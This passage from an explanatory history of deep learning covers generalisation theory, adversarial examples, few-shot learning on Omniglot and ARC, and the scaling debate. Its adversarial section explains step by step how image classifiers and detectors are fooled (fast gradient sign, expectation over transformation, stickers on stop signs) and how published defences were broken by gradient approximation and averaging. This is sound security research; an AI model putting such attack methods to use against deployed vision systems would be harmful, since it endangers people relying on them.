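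Theorists have made some progress. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved a meaningful bound on the error that a network with more weights than training examples would make on new data. The network sorted handwritten digits into two groups. They examined the solution that training had found instead of counting every possible setting of the weights. The bound was still several times the error they measured. Researchers can also often use measured trends called scaling laws to predict how much a larger language model will improve, but these trends don't explain why it improves.

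The dispute is therefore partly settled. Very large networks can generalise, and neither local minima nor overfitting prevents it, but researchers still lack the general conditions and bounds that Jackel expected by 2000.

Vapnik remained critical of deep learning after its success. A handout by Vapnik had listed neural networks beside support vector machines among methods that "can generalize in high dimensional spaces", so Vapnik's objection was not simply that they didn't work. *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (Lipton, 2015) reports a talk in which Vapnik argued that real knowledge comes from understanding the mathematics, and challenged the audience to define deep learning. When some of them defended it by comparing it to the brain, Vapnik asked, "do you know how the brain works?"

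## Were adversarial examples a defect that would soon be fixed?

The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 could name objects in pictures it had never seen, but some changes too small for people to notice made its answers badly wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues called the altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Over the next few years, researchers proposed dozens of ways to remove the defect, and most failed. Image classifiers still have the defect thirteen years later.

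### How small changes add up

Backpropagation normally keeps the picture fixed and calculates how to adjust the weights. Szegedy and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every picture they tried. In one demonstration, a network of the winning design labelled a series of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 1.7 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

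Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified them correctly 51% of the time. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large made it misclassify them every time.

Changes designed to fool one network could also fool another. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data and designed changes to fool the first. When slightly enlarged, these changes raised the second network's error rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size left it at 2.7%. The weakness therefore couldn't be just an accident of one training run.

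Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Take the weighted sum that a single unit computes. To raise this total as much as possible, increase every input that has a positive weight and decrease every input that has a negative one. If there are n inputs, the weights have an average size of m, and each input changes by ε, the total rises by

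ε × m × n

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose a logistic unit multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing one input by one brightness step, or 1/255 of the full range, can raise the total by only 0.00004, but changing every input in the direction that raises the total adds 5.9. If the total was −3, it becomes 2.9, and the unit's output goes from 0.05 to 0.95.

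The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so the total typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. The total also depends on the number of inputs. In a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the best-chosen changes of one step would add only 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave mostly linearly, much like this single unit. Their "fast gradient sign method" uses backpropagation to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. When they changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by a quarter of the full range, the digits were still readable, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them.

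They then tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered pictures with the correct labels. The error rate on altered pictures fell to 17.9%. They called knowledge of the flaw "an opportunity to fix it", and pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can at least represent a function that resists such changes. But they acknowledged that this didn't show training would find such a function, the same gap that had separated the proofs about perceptrons from the guess about extra layers. They had also tested the network mainly against the attack used in training.

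*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's response is less linear in the direction of a fast-gradient attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The sum above explains why linear models are vulnerable, but it is at best part of the explanation for deep networks.

### Stop signs and a turtle

An attacker who alters a real object has less control than one who can edit every pixel of a digital file, because a camera may see the object from any distance or angle. By 2016, researchers had shown that a close-up photograph of a printed adversarial picture could still fool a classifier, which raised the worry that someone might alter a stop sign to deceive a self-driving car.

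*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) reported tests that seemed to dispel this worry. The researchers used three existing methods to alter pictures of stop signs so that they would fool YOLO, a standard object detector. They then printed the pictures on ordinary paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO recognised the signs.

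| Printed sign | Recognised at 0.5 metres | Recognised at 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% |

Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely made a mistake, though it mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two video frames. They concluded that a car could rely on the majority of frames, and that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances", which is more cautious than their title.

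Quartz reported that Goodfellow read the results differently and thought the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. The table supports both readings. At half a metre, two of the methods roughly halved the recognition rate. At 1.5 metres, the attacks had no visible effect, but the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs, so the test at that distance was weak.

Lu and colleagues had asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". Athalye (2017) replied within about a week, on 17 July, in an OpenAI post titled *Robust adversarial inputs*. Athalye confirmed that standard examples are easily disrupted. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% was enough for a classifier to recognise the cat again. But Athalye had also made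 pictures that fooled the classifier at many sizes and angles.

The method, expectation over transformation, optimises for many views of an object instead of one. At each step, the program generates random views of the altered object, varying distance, rotation and lighting, and changes the object's colouring in the direction that best fools the classifier on average. On 31 October 2017, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues announced that they had applied this to solid objects (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*). They 3D-printed a turtle coloured to be classified as a rifle and a baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten. It always classified prints of the same objects correctly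 when they had normal colouring.

This settled the question for classifiers, but Lu's group had mainly been writing about detectors, which have to find an object before they can name it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports another attack from that summer, in which a few black and white stickers made a classifier misread a stop sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had first cropped each frame to the sign, so the classifier didn't have to find it.

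In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors on pictures and videos from that study and reported the results in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group suggested that detectors place their boxes inexactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box and loses its effect. They said that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical object that could fool a detector, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

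Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) produced that evidence themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They optimised a pattern over many video frames, printed it and stuck it on a stop sign. Their most extreme pattern reduced the detection rate to 37%, compared with 74% for a real sign nearby. The pattern was obvious to the eye, and milder ones rarely worked on real signs. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed too. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then described stickers that made a detector miss a real stop sign, and others that made it detect stop signs where there were none.

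Physical adversarial objects are therefore possible, for detectors as well as classifiers, but papers differ on how much they matter on the road. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over a road sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still calls adversarial examples a huge risk for such cars.

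### Defences that failed

Meanwhile, other researchers were trying to protect classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Their designers claimed that these defences worked even against an attacker who knew the network's weights. The paper left out two defences that came with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers who didn't know the weights.

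Seven of the nine defenses failed, six completely and one partly. The table gives some of the accuracy figures. The designers used different data and limits, so the rows are not comparable.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its designers measured it | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Converting brightness to a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing the picture or rebuilding it from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
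| Moving the picture towards a more probable one before classifying it | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |

The original tests were misleading because most attacks need a gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. All seven defences made the gradient useless without making the network much harder to fool. Attacks that relied on the gradient then failed, and the designers mistook this for robustness.

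The first defence in the table, thermometer encoding, does this by turning brightness values into coarse codes. Both 0.66 and 0.67, for example, become 1111110000. The gradient is therefore usually zero, as it is with the perceptron's hard threshold. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. This approximation was good enough to guide the attack. Accuracy fell to zero without adversarial training, and a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training did worse than one that had adversarial training alone.

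The random resizing defence relied on the attacker not knowing which size the program would use. Its designers had called an attack that accounted for many sizes "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging over random sizes, the same method that had produced the turtle.

Some warning signs were visible in the designers' own results. An attacker who knows a network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. But the thermometer encoding paper had reported 80% accuracy against an attack that used the network's weights and only 67% against pictures designed to fool a different network. The stronger attacker had done worse, which suggested that the attack was flawed.

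One of the two defences that survived was a stronger form of adversarial training, from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT. It repeats two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, alter each training picture in several small steps that increase the error, never moving any pixel beyond a set limit.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures.

The attacks in the first step have to be generated afresh each time, because old ones lose their effect as the weights change. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, a network trained this way classified 47% of test pictures correctly when attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network scored 95% on unaltered pictures and close to zero under attack. The other defense that survived was a variant of adversarial training whose designers had made weaker claims.

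After this, researchers began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but the results were hardly better. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. In most cases, they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended network under attack.

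Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. They had chosen the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate the failure rate of all defences. But they chose them before they knew the outcome and reported every case. They also contacted the designers, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

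Athalye and colleagues noted that defending is harder than attacking, because one successful attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The same pattern appears in language models, including those that accept images, for which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no satisfactory defence.

### Bugs or features?

The repeated failures made it more important to know what causes adversarial examples. Many researchers had treated them as errors caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the huge number of possible pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that they arise because networks respond to patterns that people can't see but that help identify objects.

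"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defined its terms for a task with two categories, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any number computed from a picture. It is useful if the feature times the label is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every picture. Suppose a faint texture averages 0.02 in dogs (+1) and −0.02 in cats (−1). A network can improve its accuracy by using it. But an attacker who can shift the texture by 0.05 can make its average negative in dogs and positive in cats, so it is useful but not robust.

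To find out whether such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues did the following with CIFAR-10:

1. They took each training picture, such as a dog, and chose a new category at random, such as "cat".
2. They made a tiny adversarial change so that an ordinary network classified the dog as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, almost the whole training set now looked mislabelled.
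4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with their true labels.

The new network classified ordinary test pictures with good accuracy, even though the visible content of its training pictures had no connection with their labels. The tiny adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that real cats also have. This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both learn the same patterns from similar data.

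In a second experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to produce a version of each picture that kept mainly the features this network relied on. An ordinary network trained on the new pictures became fairly robust without adversarial training of its own. When they used an ordinary network to produce the pictures instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. So the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

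The replies limited the claim without overturning the experiments. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use useful but fragile features, so a network trained on them learns nothing useful about real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but answered that as long as such features exist, ordinary training will pick them up and the network will be vulnerable. Gabriel Goh noted that their definition of these features would also cover a mixture of a robust feature and a useless fragile one. They agreed, but replied that a network trained on such mixtures would not have done well in their experiment.

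Later work has questioned what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small details that people also notice, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they should not be called features, because if they were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general descriptions of pictures from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

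This dispute is partly settled. The 2019 experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples are only bugs, and Nakkiran's examples refute the view that they are only features. It is still unclear how many are bugs and how many are features.

### How robust are classifiers now?

Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8 steps out of 255, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a score of 70.69% for a 2023 model. That model had fallen to fifth place in the rankings in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The top-ranked model is from Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who reported an accuracy of about 74% in 2024. The best ordinary networks classify nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

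ImageNet is harder, so researchers use a limit of 4 steps. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a model that gets 62.12% of pictures right under attack and 78.80% without one. The second figure is about the same as the accuracy of an ordinary network from 2015, so robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The size of that loss isn't fixed, though. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares two networks of the same design and size, and the one that scored higher under attack (53.1% against 38.8%) also did better on unaltered pictures.

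These scores may be too high, since a better attack could lower them. They also cover only one kind of change. Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against other kinds, such as large changes to a few pixels.

Perfect accuracy under attack may not be a sensible goal. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from the effects of larger models and more data to predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%. They showed people altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some changes within the attack's size limit make a tiny picture look like something else, so the original label is no longer right. The human study was small, but it suggests that the gap left to close is about 16 percentage points rather than 26.

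The early hope of a quick fix was wrong. Adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 47% to about 74% since 2018, but progress has been slow and has required a lot of computation. Whether anyone can build a classifier as robust as a person remains open. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses the question theoretically, but even a proof that most networks are vulnerable would allow for exceptions, and training might find one. People can recognise a turtle from any angle and in any colouring, so robust recognition is possible, but nobody knows whether a network trained on labelled pictures can achieve it.

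## Could machines learn a new task from a few examples?

A person can often recognise a new kind of object after seeing one example, but the ImageNet networks learned from about 1,200 pictures of each category. In 2013 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum wrote that machines typically needed "hundreds or thousands of examples" to learn a visual category. Many researchers concluded that a machine could learn as people do only if its designers built in some knowledge of how the world is structured.

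Neural networks can now learn a new task or category from a handful of examples, which is called few-shot learning. But they do so after a huge amount of earlier training, and it is still unclear how much of that training they need.

### One drawing of a letter

The best-known test of the claim is Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used it to compare people with computer programs. In the main task, the learner sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The programs could first be trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, along with recordings of people drawing them.

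The researchers' own model, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the simple movements that make up each stroke, and where the strokes join. From the other alphabets, the model learns which movements and joins are common. When it sees a new picture, it looks for the programs with the highest value of

P(program) × P(picture | program)

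The model looks for programs that could have drawn the letter, using a calculation of the same form as the one in IBM's speech recogniser. It then works out how well each of the 20 candidates fits those programs. Two people's drawings of the same letter may share few pixels, but the same program could easily have produced both.

In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), the three researchers reviewed the original results and added new ones. They also cut the background training to five alphabets, which they considered closer to a person's experience.

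| Learner | Error rate after 30 alphabets | Error rate after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | about 4% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | about 30% |

People could probably do better than their 4.5% error rate, because they had answered quickly and earned nothing for accuracy. The best network of 2015 had an error rate of 8.0%, helped by many artificially altered training pictures.

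The prototypical network, which came later, was trained on thousands of small tests, each with one example per character, so that it would get better at learning from one example. Its designers had reported an error rate of 4.0%, but on an easier version of the task, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. They had also rotated the training characters by quarter turns to make four times as many.

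Within three years, other networks did beat people on the original task. One reached an error rate of 1.5% with rotated and distorted training pictures, and *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reported 1.1%. But accuracy on this test was only part of the challenge. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), the creators of Omniglot still considered the challenge unsolved, because deep networks had reached human accuracy only with heavy use of altered pictures.

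Omniglot's four other tasks involved drawing. When Bayesian Program Learning drew new examples of a character, judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. By 2019 no other program had attempted all five tasks.

### Built in or learned?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) proposed that machines need causal models of the world, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts. As one example, they noted that a person can learn an Atari game in minutes, while the networks of the time typically practised for hundreds of hours.

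A journal published the article in 2017 with replies from other researchers. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind agreed with much of the list but wanted machines to acquire these abilities with as little hand-engineering as possible. Steven Hansen and colleagues argued that a network could gain the necessary knowledge through earlier learning. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, by contrast, objected that causal models of this kind were only a start.

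The disagreement was over whether a network could acquire this knowledge by learning from scratch on ever larger data sets. Lake and his co-authors doubted that it could, but they did not insist that all of the knowledge must be present from the beginning, and the 2019 review allowed for causal and compositional parts that were "learned or built in".

### Examples in a prompt

In 2020 OpenAI tried something close to that with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It had trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Tom Brown and colleagues described the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A shortened version of one of their prompts looks like this:

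> Translate English to French:
> sea otter => loutre de mer
> peppermint => menthe poivrée
> cheese =>

The model continues the text, ideally with "fromage". Its weights stay the same throughout. The examples affect the answer because each prediction depends on everything earlier in the prompt, so different examples produce different activity in the network's units. The model keeps nothing from the prompt afterward.

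Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes of model on dozens of tasks, with no example, one example or as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. Performance generally rose with the number of examples, and larger models gained more from them. These are the largest model's scores for addition:

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
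| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, could do two-digit addition only about half the time, even with examples.

### Was GPT-3 recalling tasks it had already seen?

GPT-3 may have already learned tasks such as addition and translation from internet text, with the examples merely showing it which task to perform. Brown and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and said they could not tell how much the model was learning from the prompt. For arithmetic, they ruled out the simplest explanation, that GPT-3 had memorized the answers. They searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting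 a calculation.

Later experiments produced evidence for both sides:

- Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with random labels, so that a gloomy film review might carry the label "positive". Accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points, so on these tasks the models were hardly using the labels to learn the rule.
- Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that models did arithmetic much better with numbers that were common in their training text. In some cases the gap between the most and least common numbers was over 70 points.
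- Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but large ones tended to follow it, against everything they had learned about what "positive" means.
- Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network from scratch on randomly generated linear functions. Given examples of a new function with 20 unknown weights, it predicted further values almost as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

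The last experiment is the strongest evidence of real learning from a prompt, because the network could not have memorized a random function that was absent from its training data. But that data included millions of functions of the same kind. None of the four experiments shows that a language model can learn a type of task unlike anything in its training.

### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test of how well machines learn a new task from a few examples. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that being good at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a task that neither it nor its developers have prepared for.

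Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the second grid, the black squares inside the loops are yellow and everything else is unchanged. The solver sees a few such pairs and then has to produce the second grid for a new first grid. Every puzzle has a different, unstated rule. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the contest that his foundation runs.

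On ARC, François Chollet's test of learning from a few examples, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5%. Simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50%. Chollet thought language models did poorly because they store millions of small programs and retrieve the one that fits the prompt, but can't assemble a new program when none fits. He had long recommended combining neural networks with a search for programs.

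### o3 and the cost of an answer

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. It made six attempts at each puzzle for the lower score, at about $26 per puzzle, and 1,024 for the higher score, at about $4,560. A person could be paid roughly $5 to solve one. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for practice, but ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much they had helped.

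Chollet suspected that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning for one that worked, but acknowledged that he was speculating. He therefore saw the result as support for his view that models needed a new method, and wrote that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 this far. In 2025, The Decoder reports, he pointed out that GPT-4.5, a very large model, still did badly on ARC. His claim about the older models held up. But o3 was built on a language model and, if he was right, searched through sentences, whereas he had expected a search through formal programs that a computer could run and check.

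He also predicted that a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, might reduce o3's score to under 30% even with a great deal of computation, while a smart person would score over 95%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released, which differed from the one ARC Prize had first tested, scored under 3% on these puzzles at its low and medium settings.

### From 3% to 95%

At least two untrained testers solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though that doesn't mean any single person would solve them all. AI systems took about a year and a half to catch up. The figures below come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*, and a dash means no score is given.

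| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 87.5% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 (released) | – | under 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
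| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The cost per puzzle also fell. Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle, while the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20. That winner had trained on many invented puzzles, and it adjusted its weights again on the examples in each test puzzle.

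Chollet was less impressed by these gains than by o3. In remarks to Fast Company quoted on the forum *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he called them "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. This is the recall objection applied to invented puzzles instead of web pages. He expected the same thing to happen to his next test, at greater expense.

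By the end of 2026, much smaller set-ups could do well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winner that year scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model, four modest graphics chips and no internet connection. Several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another step revised their answers. This method is closer to the one Chollet originally recommended than o3's was, by his description.

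### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. At first the leading models scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. If the models' success on ARC-AGI-2 had reflected a general ability to learn new tasks, they would probably have started with much higher scores, so these results seemed to support Chollet's complaint.

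Part of the problem, though, was the way ARC Prize ran the test. Its standard set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and kept only the notes the model chose to write. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it. ARC Prize replied that it tested every model under the same conditions to make the comparison fair.

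It later adopted both approaches. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, for about $19,000. At its "low" reasoning setting the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. The weights were the same, so the lower scores in the standard set-up mainly reflect how poorly the model kept track of what it had found out. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, and it scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

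Before the launch, ARC Prize wrongly expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer moves than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. By this measure, it learned each game from less experience than people did.

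Chollet's forecast was also too cautious. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said after Astra's result that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

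### How much has to come first?

Deep networks can learn a new task from a few examples, despite earlier claims that they could not. Some of the training for ARC-AGI-2 may have prepared models for its puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3 players still have to work out each game's rules, and Astra did so in fewer moves than most people.

The case for built-in structure is harder to judge. Astra's notes on the games included a compact notation of its own for objects, positions and planned moves. Marcus, who had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked. The notes suggest that explicit models help a system learn quickly, as Lake and Ullman's group had argued. But Astra wrote this notation during the games, which fits the reply that a network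 can acquire such structure by learning.

Nobody has shown that a machine can reach this level with as little preparation as a person. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, thousands of times the number of words a child hears by age 13, and its successors had far more training. In the Omniglot test with five alphabets, the program with built-in knowledge of drawing made about a seventh as many errors as the prototypical network.

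Some recent results suggest that much of the prior training may be unnecessary. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3, which was trained on a large part of the web, had scored 0% on the private version. Vakde's network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but by December 2026 another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, had reached 35.69% on that test's public leaderboard.

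Built-in knowledge can also replace some training. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program combines hand-written pattern detectors with a search for short rules, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Adding it to the winning network from 2025 raised the score to 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. All these systems remain far behind the large models, and it is not yet clear whether the gap is due to missing data, missing structure or less effort.

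## Would making language models larger stop paying off?

GPT-3 learned more from the examples in a prompt than smaller models did, and many people expected still larger models to improve further. Others thought the gains would soon run out, or that no language model of any size could get past certain limits. Models kept improving as they got larger, but companies also changed how they trained them, and people still disagree about how much of the improvement came from size.

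### The bitter lesson

Scaling means improving a model by using more weights, more data and more computation. Sutton (2019) made the best-known general case for it in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay dated 13 March. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, thought AI researchers kept repeating the same pattern. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. Eventually a method that relies on search or learning overtakes the program, because computers have become much cheaper. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. They fit the pattern fairly well, although the chess computer Deep Blue also depended on thousands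 of features that people had chosen by hand.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere in the process. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. They also labelled the training data and chose a suitable network for each problem.

Brooks also objected to the cost and energy use. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, which he called unsustainable, and chips were improving more slowly than before. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20.

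Sutton and Brooks disagreed less about design than the titles of their essays suggest. Sutton accepted convolution, and mainly opposed building in what people believe about the contents of the world, such as objects and space. Brooks was right that universities would fall behind because of the cost, but companies found the money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

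### Language models in particular

In 2020 Gwern described two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps with prediction. In the weak version, people still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, and large computers help them search for those parts.

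In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, Marcus disagreed with the strong version. He called scaling laws observations that might not hold forever, and suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. Larger models were getting better at predicting text, but he saw much less progress in truthfulness and reasoning. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI.

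LeCun, who had defended neural networks when most of the field dismissed them, thought that language models in particular were limited. He made at least three separate arguments:

- **Missing knowledge.** In a January 2022 interview he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too, but he believed no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.
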